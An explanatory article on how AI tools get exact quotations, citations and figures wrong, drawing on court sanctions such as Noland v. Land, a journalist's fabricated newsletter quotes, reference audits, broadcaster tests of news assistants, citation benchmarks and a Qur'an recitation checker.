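Few tests ask a model for the exact words of a particular document, but lawyers, journalists and scientists do in their work, and some of the answers are published. Courts keep some of the best records of the resulting errors because judges look up the decisions that lawyers quote to them.

### A brief with 21 invented quotations

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, appealed to the California Court of Appeal after losing an employment case against the property company Land of the Free. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations attributed to earlier court decisions. The judges found that 21 of them were fabricated and that the reply brief contained many more fabrications. Most of the decisions he quoted exist, but many have nothing to do with the point he cited them for, and a few don't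 exist.

| Decision cited | What the brief took from it | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) | A quotation about repeated motions for summary judgment | Real, but never mentions summary judgment |
| *Regency Health Services v. Superior Court* (1998) | A quotation about postponing hearings | Real, but not about postponements |
| *Peake v. Underwood* (2014) | A ruling that a second motion without new facts is frivolous | Real, but the penalty there was for a frivolous pleading |
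| *Heckert v. MacDonald* (1989) | The phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" | Real, but about lawyers' fees, and contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" |
| *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* (2020) | Penalties for false claims of hardship | Apparently doesn't exist |

Part of the *Schimmel* quotation closely follows a California statute, which bars a party from asking twice for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on the same issues unless it can show "newly discovered facts or circumstances or a change of law". The invented quotation repeats that phrase but ends it with "a change in the law". It then adds that the rule applies even if the court denied the first motion on procedural grounds. That was Noland's situation, so the sentence directly supported the brief's argument, but the judges knew of no decision that contains it. California's Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the statute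 doesn't stop a court from reconsidering its own rulings.

A model could have learned the statute's wording almost verbatim without learning which decisions discuss it. But the wording may also have been in Mostafavi's own draft, so the match doesn't prove that the model recalled it.

Mostafavi told the court that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He didn't read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Nothing in the court's account suggests that he gave any of the tools the text of the decisions.

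James Mixon, managing attorney of the appeal court district that heard the case, names the checking tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025) and concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the opinion doesn't describe those tools' replies, and a lawyer who didn't read the final text could have missed a warning. *GhostCite* (2026) offers better evidence. It tested whether language models could judge if citations were valid, and they averaged 38 per cent accuracy, with most doing worse than random guessing.

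The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and had copies of the opinion sent to Noland and the State Bar. He had argued that the errors were isolated and that the "substantive legal authorities remain sound", in effect that the gist was right. The judges replied that Noland's arguments had no merit, and that real cases Mostafavi hadn't cited would not excuse the invented ones.

### Quotations in a journalist's newsletter

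Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, became a fellow of its publisher, Mediahuis, in October 2025 and wrote a newsletter about journalism and democracy. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reports that an NRC investigation found fake quotations in 15 of his 53 pieces. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that NRC found "dozens" of them.

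Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, uncovered the problem. He had read Vandermeersch's piece about a *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) special issue on the future of journalism, and suspected that the piece contained errors made by AI. According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), the piece quoted eight people, and van den Bos couldn't find the quotations anywhere. The Irish news site The Journal reported that seven of the people quoted in the newsletter told NRC they had not made the statements.

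Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He had the original reports but didn't go back to them. He gave two accounts of how the quotations arose. In one, he put quotation marks around words that he should have presented as paraphrase. In the other, he wrote in *I am admitting my mistake*, published in his newsletter Press and Democracy, that language models produce "irresistible quotes" that a writer is tempted to use.

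The difference matters because a model summarising a report has the exact words in its context and only needs to copy them. If Vandermeersch added the quotation marks himself, the model may have summarised correctly. The CJR article's writer, who was among those misquoted, rejects that explanation because there was no original statement to paraphrase. This objection is convincing for the piece about the special issue, but the other posts may have gone wrong in either way.

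Vandermeersch had often urged colleagues to keep a human check on AI, and Mediahuis had rules requiring one. He also admitted that he had known some of the quotations were wrong and had not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him in March 2026.

### Invented references in scientific papers

A scientific reference also has to be exact, since a paper with the given title either exists or doesn't. This makes references much easier to check in bulk than quotations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. The team worked in stages:

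1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes of academic work, which matched 95.1 per cent of the references.
2. A small language model removed references to non-academic sources, and the software re-read garbled titles and searched again. This left 1.54 per cent unmatched.
3. The software looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

Some real references still fail all three stages because they are badly formatted or because no index covers the work. To account for these, Zhao and colleagues used the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if a server receives 100,000 references a month and the number unmatched rises from 500 to 900, the method counts 400 as hallucinated but doesn't identify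 which ones.

The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random tenth of the papers. That sample averages under 300,000 references a month, and 0.27 per cent of that is about 800, so they must have multiplied the result by ten. With a sample this large, chance error is small, so the estimate depends mainly on whether the normal error rate stayed the same after 2022.

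The excess of unmatched references was larger in fields where more authors appear to write with AI. We wouldn't expect that pattern if the rate had risen because authors now cite more obscure sources or because the indexes don't yet include the newest papers, though either could have contributed. The correlation across arXiv subfields was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

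The baseline also protects the estimate from errors in reading PDFs, which have misled other audits. Software can lose a space inside an identifier or mistake part of a table for a reference, and either error looks like an invented citation. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, but a re-audit of the papers led to a correction. Zhao and colleagues' method subtracts PDF-reading errors if they were as common before ChatGPT as after it.

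The true number is probably higher than the audit's estimate. The audit checked only titles and tolerated spelling differences, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors or year would pass, as would one with a slightly misremembered title. It also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, and some invented references may have spread far enough to pass that test. The audit therefore finds mainly references to papers that don't exist and misses many that get the details of a real paper wrong.

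The pattern of invented references is consistent with what is known about models' memory. GhostCite found that 13 models invented between 14 and 95 per cent of the citations they produced. The models cited well-known titles repeatedly and were more likely to make up less prominent ones, much as Smith and colleagues' models did better on topics with more published work. The share of invented citations also rose from 28 per cent for papers dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025, many of which probably appeared too late for the models' training.

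The invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports the same pattern at computational linguistics conferences, where the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025, and most of those papers contained only a few.

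### Court cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It listed 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed Charlotin in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The database labels fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources separately, and a case can have all three labels. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

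The errors may be shifting from invented cases to invented quotations from real ones. In *Mata*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, whereas most of the decisions cited in *Noland* were real. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. One explanation is that newer models recall more real case names, or find them by searching, but still can't reproduce what the judges wrote.

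Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, but part of it may be because some cases are added late. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, and about 150 were added in the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. The count would also fall if errors became harder to spot, even if they were just as common.

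Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Courts often don't learn which tool produced the error. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name one, and about half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model. Between 30 and 40 of the 117 name a product sold to lawyers, so specialist tools don't remove the risk.

### Why people miss the errors

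The defendants' lawyers in *Noland* had good reason to look for faults in Mostafavi's briefs, but they seem to have learned of the false quotations only when the court raised them. Scientific reviewers miss invented references too. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there.

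A false quotation is hard to notice when the claim it supports is true or sounds true. A lawyer who knows the rule on repeated motions would recognise most of the *Schimmel* quotation as a fair statement of it, and might not wonder whether the court had written those words. A paraphrase of the rule would do no harm, but quotation marks turn it into a false claim about what the court said, even if it states the law correctly. A model that recalls only the gist therefore causes more trouble with quotations than with summaries.

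Invented quotations also sound right, since a model learns how judges and experts usually sound. The CJR writer spent many minutes searching for a time they might have talked about "immersive knowledge", the phrase in the quotation Vandermeersch had published. Google's AI summary pointed to another person's speech that quoted the writer on a different subject. If the supposed speaker has to check, an ordinary reader has little chance of noticing.

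Quotation marks add to the problem because they conventionally mean that the words were copied from the source, so a reader who might question a paraphrase tends to trust a quotation. A language model, however, can write a quotation mark after "the court held" because it is a likely next token, without having any passage to copy. As a bankruptcy judge cited in *Noland* observed, AI tools are more likely to make up an authority when few or no real ones meet the user's request. An invented quotation can then appear where a careful writer would have found no support.

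Checks often confirm only that a source exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong point will still turn up in a search of the standard legal databases. Most of the decisions cited in *Noland* would have passed such a check. Searching the decisions for the quoted words would have exposed the error, but that requires opening each source. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented papers, and harder to detect.

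Asking a model for the source of an invented citation can produce more invented material. When the court and the other side challenged the lawyers in *Mata*, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, with further false citations inside them. Invented references can also enter the databases people use to check citations. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists.

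### Incidents cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often a model's quotations or references are wrong, because people report errors but not briefs whose quotations were all correct. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work. Most of what they produced, accurate or not, will never appear in a database.

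Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases by dividing the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the number of American entries Charlotin had then, about 955. The 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, so the rate looks lower than the risk to someone who does use it. The 955 include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, which lowers the rate further. *Noland*, for example, counts only because the judges caught errors that the opposing lawyers had missed. Charlotin may be right that there aren't many cases, "all things considered", but his database can't settle the question.

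The reference audit has a better denominator, because it covers all the references the team collected, not only those that someone complained about. But nobody knows how many of those references came from a model. On arXiv, 0.39 per cent of references were hallucinated. If models supplied one reference in ten, 3.9 per cent of the references they supplied were inventions that the authors missed. If they supplied one in fifty, the figure would be about 20 per cent. Authors also delete some invented references before submitting a paper, so the rate in the models' original answers must be higher than this calculation gives.

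In Vandermeersch's newsletter, the figure of 15 in 53 posts, or 28 per cent, describes one writer, whom a reporter investigated because he already suspected a problem. It also counts posts rather than quotations, so it doesn't measure how often a tool gets quotations wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to choose the questions in advance and check every answer against its source, including the answers that look right.

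## News assistants that search the web

Broadcasters have tested several AI assistants that search the web by asking them the same news questions and having their journalists grade every reply. Searching should help, because it can put the exact figure or sentence in the model's context. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on short factual questions, but search helped much less with statistics on American counties. An assistant takes several steps between the question and the answer, and it can lose an exact detail at any of them.

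### From search to citation

Suppose a user asks what share of tenants in the housing charity's report spend more than half their income on rent. The assistant works roughly like this:

1. The model turns the question into search terms, and a search engine returns a list of pages. If last year's report ranks above this year's, the assistant may report last year's figure.
2. Software opens some of the pages and selects the passages that seem closest to the question. It may pick the press summary, which says "more than a third", and skip the page that gives 37 per cent.
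3. The selected passages go into the context next to the question. One may give 37 per cent for the city and another 29 per cent for the whole country, without the headings that told them apart.
4. The model writes the answer. Nothing forces it to copy, so it can reword a quotation or attach the right figure to the wrong place.
5. The model or the software adds links. A link may lead to the charity's home page, or to an article that never mentions the figure.

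The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) with the BBC. The toolkit contains real examples of these failures. Microsoft's Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members. It had correctly reported a Canadian news story from 2023, but the number rose to 32 when Sweden joined in 2024. ChatGPT wrote that the UK and Europe had seen only seven cases of bird flu, but seven was the figure for the UK alone. It also linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040.

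### What the journalists found

The BBC ran its first test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. According to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC sources where possible. It normally blocks these companies from its websites but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects marked the answers and found significant issues, meaning faults that could materially mislead a user, in 51 per cent of them.

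Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) adds that 19 per cent of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, including wrong numbers and dates. Copilot, for example, was wrong by a factor of three about how many prisoners Britain had released early. Advanced Television also reports that 13 per cent of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or made up. That figure seems to be the eight faulty quotations divided by the 62 answers that quoted the BBC, both of which Tobitt reports. Because an answer can contain several quotations, the share of quotations that were wrong was probably lower.

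The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a later, larger test by the BBC and the EBU. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters marked 2,709 answers.

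They found significant issues in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with it, which is about one in 21 of all answers. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot. The accuracy category covers names, numbers, dates and descriptions of events together, so there is no separate rate for wrong figures.

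Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers, and 42 per cent contained no link to a specific page. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing issues falls from 31 to about 18 per cent, and the share with any significant issue falls from 45 to about 34 per cent. Gemini often wrote "according to CBC News" or similar and then linked to other outlets or to nothing. The EBU suspects that Gemini did this because it was asked to use a particular broadcaster. If so, it would happen less often with ordinary questions.

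The share of answers marked as having a significant issue ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Each broadcaster marked only about 120 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. Part of the gap may come from how well the assistants handle each language, and part from how strictly the journalists marked. The journalists also worked for organisations that are pressing regulators to act on AI assistants.

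The results for individual questions are more informative about exact figures. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll in Myanmar had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The answer to both questions is a single number, but the death toll rose for weeks, so the web has many different totals that were each correct on the day, just as it has several official values for the same quarter's GDP. Search finds all of them, and the model has to work out which is the latest.

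### A rewritten quotation and a misplaced figure

An assistant can alter a quotation even when it has found the right article. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite trade union, and linked to a BBC article. The table shows the article's wording beside Perplexity's.

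| Graham, in the BBC article | Graham, according to Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The bottom line is that our members | Our members |
| can't afford to have | cannot withstand |
| savage pay cuts | drastic pay reductions |
| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 |
| with no mitigation | without any compensation |

The answer kept the figure but changed most of the words. The meaning is close, though "drastic" is milder than "savage", and "compensation" suggests money, while "mitigation" could be anything that softens the cut. Two other quotations in the same answer were not in any of the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them elsewhere.

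The journalists couldn't see which text the model had received. It may have had the whole article and reworded a sentence it could have copied, or the software may have passed it only a summary, so that it had no sentence to copy and composed a likely one. The same uncertainty applies to the quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter.

A news assistant can misstate a statistic using only numbers that appear in its source, so searching the source for those numbers won't reveal the error. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, the research group World Weather Attribution recorded 219 weather disasters, had enough information to investigate 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The correct share is therefore 86 per cent of the events analysed,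 but ChatGPT's version implies 11 per cent.

### Changes since the first test

Because the BBC took part in both rounds, it could compare its own results. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant issues.

| Issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 31 | 25 |
| Missing context | 22 | 13 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12 | 3 |

The BBC marked 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of that size, the fall from 51 to 37 per cent is very unlikely to be chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be. Accuracy improved for Gemini and Copilot but not for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the table may understate how much the products improved.

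When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10 per cent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey use AI chatbots for news.

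The closest thing to an update is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team using a different method. The study tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six BBC news services in six languages, producing 2,100 questions in total. The questions were about precise details, such as the number of detainees transferred from Syria to Iraq, and some of the wrong options were close to the right answer.

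Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0 per cent and GPT-5 85.0 per cent. The multiple-choice format inflates these scores. With search switched off, models got 51 to 61 per cent, far above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, even though the events happened after their training ended. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, scores fell by 11 to 13 per cent for the best systems and by 16 to 17 per cent on average across the group. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have helped it a little.

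Over 70 per cent of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or missing the relevant content. When a model found the right source, it almost always picked the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 per cent. For Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so they retrieved details that differed from those in the Hindi story.

This seems to conflict with the broadcasters' evidence that assistants misreport articles they have found, but the tasks are different. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail at a time, whereas an answer to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" runs to several paragraphs and makes dozens of claims, each of which the model has to match to the right passage. Current models are probably good at reading a single fact off a page and less reliable at combining many facts from many pages.

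### Do the citations support the claims?

Research reports put more strain on this skill. Some assistants now run dozens of searches for one question and write a long report with links throughout. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, collected such reports from 14 models on 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citation. Every pair then went through three checks:

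- whether the link opens
- whether the page is about the same subject as the sentence
- whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence

Software can do the first check alone. For the other two, the researchers used a language model as the judge, which read the sentence and the text of the page and output a 1 or a 0. This makes it practical to check thousands of citations, but the judge can misread a page just as the writer can. Earlier studies also found that such judges tend to favour answers written by the same model.

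The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Right subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject, but only 39 to 77 per cent of citations passed the factual check. At least 46 per cent of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right subject that did not, in the judge's view, support the sentence. A reader who skimmed such a page would probably accept the citation.

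The last column can count true sentences as failures, because the judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been for them. For the subject check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words. If the factual check had the same limit, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came later in the page. Onweller and colleagues reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often the judge and the reviewers agreed.

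*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) built model judges for news answers and tested them more thoroughly, comparing their verdicts with those of experts on examples that had not been used to design the judges. It also measured how well the experts agreed with each other. When experts sorted cited sources into six types, their agreement was 0.74 at first and 0.82 after the team refined the guidelines, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

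Wilde and colleagues also tell their fact-checkers to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and to pass ambiguous claims. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts therefore passes under their rule but fails under Onweller and colleagues' rule. Published accuracy rates for citations depend heavily on how judges treat such claims.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the factual check was 78.6 per cent with 2 calls, 45.9 per cent with 10 and 16.7 per cent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less over the same range, from 80.0 per cent to 57.9 per cent. The links still opened and the pages were still on the right subject. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different sources as the amount of text grows. That is plausible, but reports based on more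 searching may also make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

### Right answers credited to the wrong passage

The factual check covers only whether the cited source supports the claim, and that source can be a 40-page PDF. *CiteVQA* (2026) tests more exact citation with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents. A model must answer each question and mark the paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence, and it scores only if both are right. The benchmark's name for a correct answer with the wrong evidence is "attribution hallucination".

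According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citation also had to be right, so about a third of its correct answers had wrong citations. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76 with citations, and the best open-weight model scored 22.5. Even the top models scored only about 63 on newspapers and magazines, whose pages have complicated layouts.

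A model can answer correctly without marking the correct passage. It may know the fact from training, guess it, or read the right table and then mark the one next to it. Software built the questions and the reference evidence, so a model that found the same fact elsewhere in the document could lose a point unfairly. When the researchers gave one small model only the relevant pages, its score rose by over 13 points, so finding those pages was much of the difficulty.

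The distinction matters less to a reader checking a figure if the cited passage is nearby. If that passage is on another page of a long survey report, the reader may conclude that the figure was invented, or may find a different figure there and trust that one.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval depends on the model using the text it retrieves. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this in *Memory vs. Context?* by giving 31 open-weight models, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, statements that contradict well-known facts. One prompt said "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model answers Warsaw if it relies on its weights and London if it relies on the context. They wrote 47,299 such prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and languages.

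On average, the models gave the remembered answer 30 per cent of the time for capitals, 7 per cent for company headquarters and 58 per cent for countries' official languages. Larger models did so more often in all six categories. Smaller models relied on the context partly because they lacked the facts, and several had never learned who wrote any of the books.

In 17 of the 31 models, memory was clearly stronger for countries that people write about more often. This effect disappeared in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, perhaps because it had seen even obscure countries many times. For most models, then, a supplied document should easily override a figure that appears once in a survey report, but it may not override the memory of a famous fact that has recently changed.

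Wording could matter more than any of these factors. In Qwen3-14B, ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the plain question changed how often the model relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points. Adding a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow the context, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated text about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29 to 93 per cent in one Pythia model. In other model families, it lowered that share by as much as 39 points.

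News articles are fluent passages, so a search assistant should usually follow them. However, the experiment used no figures or dates, and its models were much smaller than those behind commercial assistants. In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Pope Francis as the current Pope in late May 2025, over a month after he died. The source ChatGPT cited correctly named Leo XIV. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death immediately after calling him the current Pope. In both cases, memory seems to have overridden the retrieved text, although an old page in the search results could also explain Copilot's error.

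Following the context can also cause errors, because the context includes the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote news questions to contain a small false premise, like one a person might introduce by misremembering a story. Models that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of the original questions correctly answered only 19 to 70 per cent of the rewritten ones correctly. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time and built its answer on it. A user who asks why the charity found that 34 per cent of tenants were struggling may get a full explanation of a figure that the charity never published.

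## Software that copies and checks exact wording

A model often rewords a source even when the text is in its context and it only has to copy. Chen and Ou measured this while building software that turns parent-teacher interviews in Taiwan into education plans for children with special needs (*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, 2026). Each plan includes quotations from the parent. Chen and Ou gave four leading models ten interview transcripts, then searched the transcripts for the quotations the models returned.

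| Model | Quotations found word for word | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

If punctuation differences don't count, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rise to 19 of 32. The sample is small, and the interviews were synthetic. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't require exact quotations, so tidying up a sentence didn't violate it.

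Models also make mistakes when explicitly asked to copy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open-weight models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers, code and random strings. On average, 52 per cent of the outputs matched exactly. One model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" inside a random key, and another stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 56 per cent of the contract passages right, though it also had to find the correct clauses and put them in a set format.

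Correct tokens usually scored much higher than the alternatives, and the errors clustered where the gap was small. Zhang and colleagues wrote an add-on that adjusts the model's scores at those points, which raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. Fine-tuning the models on copying alone raised it to 91 per cent, and using both raised it to 95 per cent. One passage in twenty would still be wrong, so a reader who needs exact wording is better off if a program supplies or checks the text.

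### A Qur'an service that looks up its text

Models can recite famous scripture from memory, but smaller ones mix up translations. *Muslim* (Elnawasany, 2026) describes an Arabic voice service in which a language model runs the conversation and selects the tools, while other software supplies the scripture. If a user asks to hear a verse, the service plays a recording of a human reciter. It takes commentary directly from files of eight classical books, and sayings of the Prophet from a collection of more than 50,000 narrations. The model still answers questions outside these collections from memory.

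Users can also recite a passage and have a program check it against the fixed text without a language model. This is difficult because printed Qur'ans use the Uthmani script, while speech-recognition software writes modern standard Arabic. Many Uthmani words have a small letter alef above the line, which standard spelling sometimes replaces with a full letter and sometimes omits. Elnawasany compiled a list of 2,290 words by aligning the whole text in the Uthmani and standard spellings, and deleting the small alef everywhere gives the right standard spelling for only 359 of them.

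The companion paper, *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (Elnawasany, 2026), describes seven steps of normalisation, which means reducing different spellings of the same text to one form:

1. Convert the characters to one standard encoding.
2. Replace each listed word that has a small alef with its standard spelling.
3. Remove vowel signs and recitation marks.
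4. Resolve any remaining small alefs by looking at the letter before them.
5. Reduce the variants of alef and of hamza, another letter, to one form each.
6. Settle a few other spelling differences involving these letters and ya.
7. Remove everything that isn't an Arabic letter and tidy the spaces.

The program applies these steps to both the recitation and the reference text. The two spellings are then identical for 90.9 per cent of the 6,236 verses. The other 567 still differ, mostly in systematic ways that the rules don't yet cover.

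It then looks for the verse in up to four passes, stopping when it has a match. The first pass finds verses that contain every recited word. The second also accepts words with the same dictionary form or root, and the third accepts verses that contain at least 60 per cent of the recited words. The last compares strings of characters, for badly garbled input. Once it has a verse, the program compares the two texts word by word and calculates

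word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the verse

One wrong word in a four-word verse gives an error rate of 0.25, and the program lists the correction. If the rate is above 0.30, it flags the verse for review. If the rate is above 0.60, it is supposed to give no answer, because it has probably found the wrong verse.

### Two failures and the shared openings

The checker passed 122 of 124 tests. Elnawasany wrote the tests, and 18 of them cover only normalisation and access to the text, so the score doesn't measure accuracy for ordinary users. The checker also identified the correct verse in all 34 transcripts from the live service that Elnawasany could label, but these were easy cases because they already matched a verse exactly.

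Both failures come from replacing "ahad" with "wahid", which also means "one". Chapter 112 opens "qul huwa llahu ahad", "say, he is God, one". In one test, the input was only the word "wahid" and the expected answer was this verse, but the program returned verse 6:19, which does contain "wahid". In the other test, the reciter gave all four verses of chapter 112 but said "wahid" for "ahad" in the first. The first four words recited all appear in 6:19, so the search started there, could not match the rest, and reported verse 112:4 with ten extra words. Verse 112:4 has five words, so the error rate should have been 2.0, far above the limit for giving an answer, but Elnawasany describes the output as confidently wrong.

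The first pass accepts any verse that contains all the words, even if a near match in another verse is more likely to be the right one. Elnawasany leaves fixing this to later work. Because the program follows fixed rules, the cause of such errors is easy to trace. An earlier version scored 99.2 per cent, but only because a missing software library had silently switched off the fourth pass.

After normalisation, 1,030 verses, or 16.5 per cent, begin with the same four words as at least one other verse. The most common opening, "O you who believe", begins 88 verses in 20 chapters. No search method can identify some verses from their openings, so rather than guess, the service asks the reciter to continue.

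### A language model as the checker

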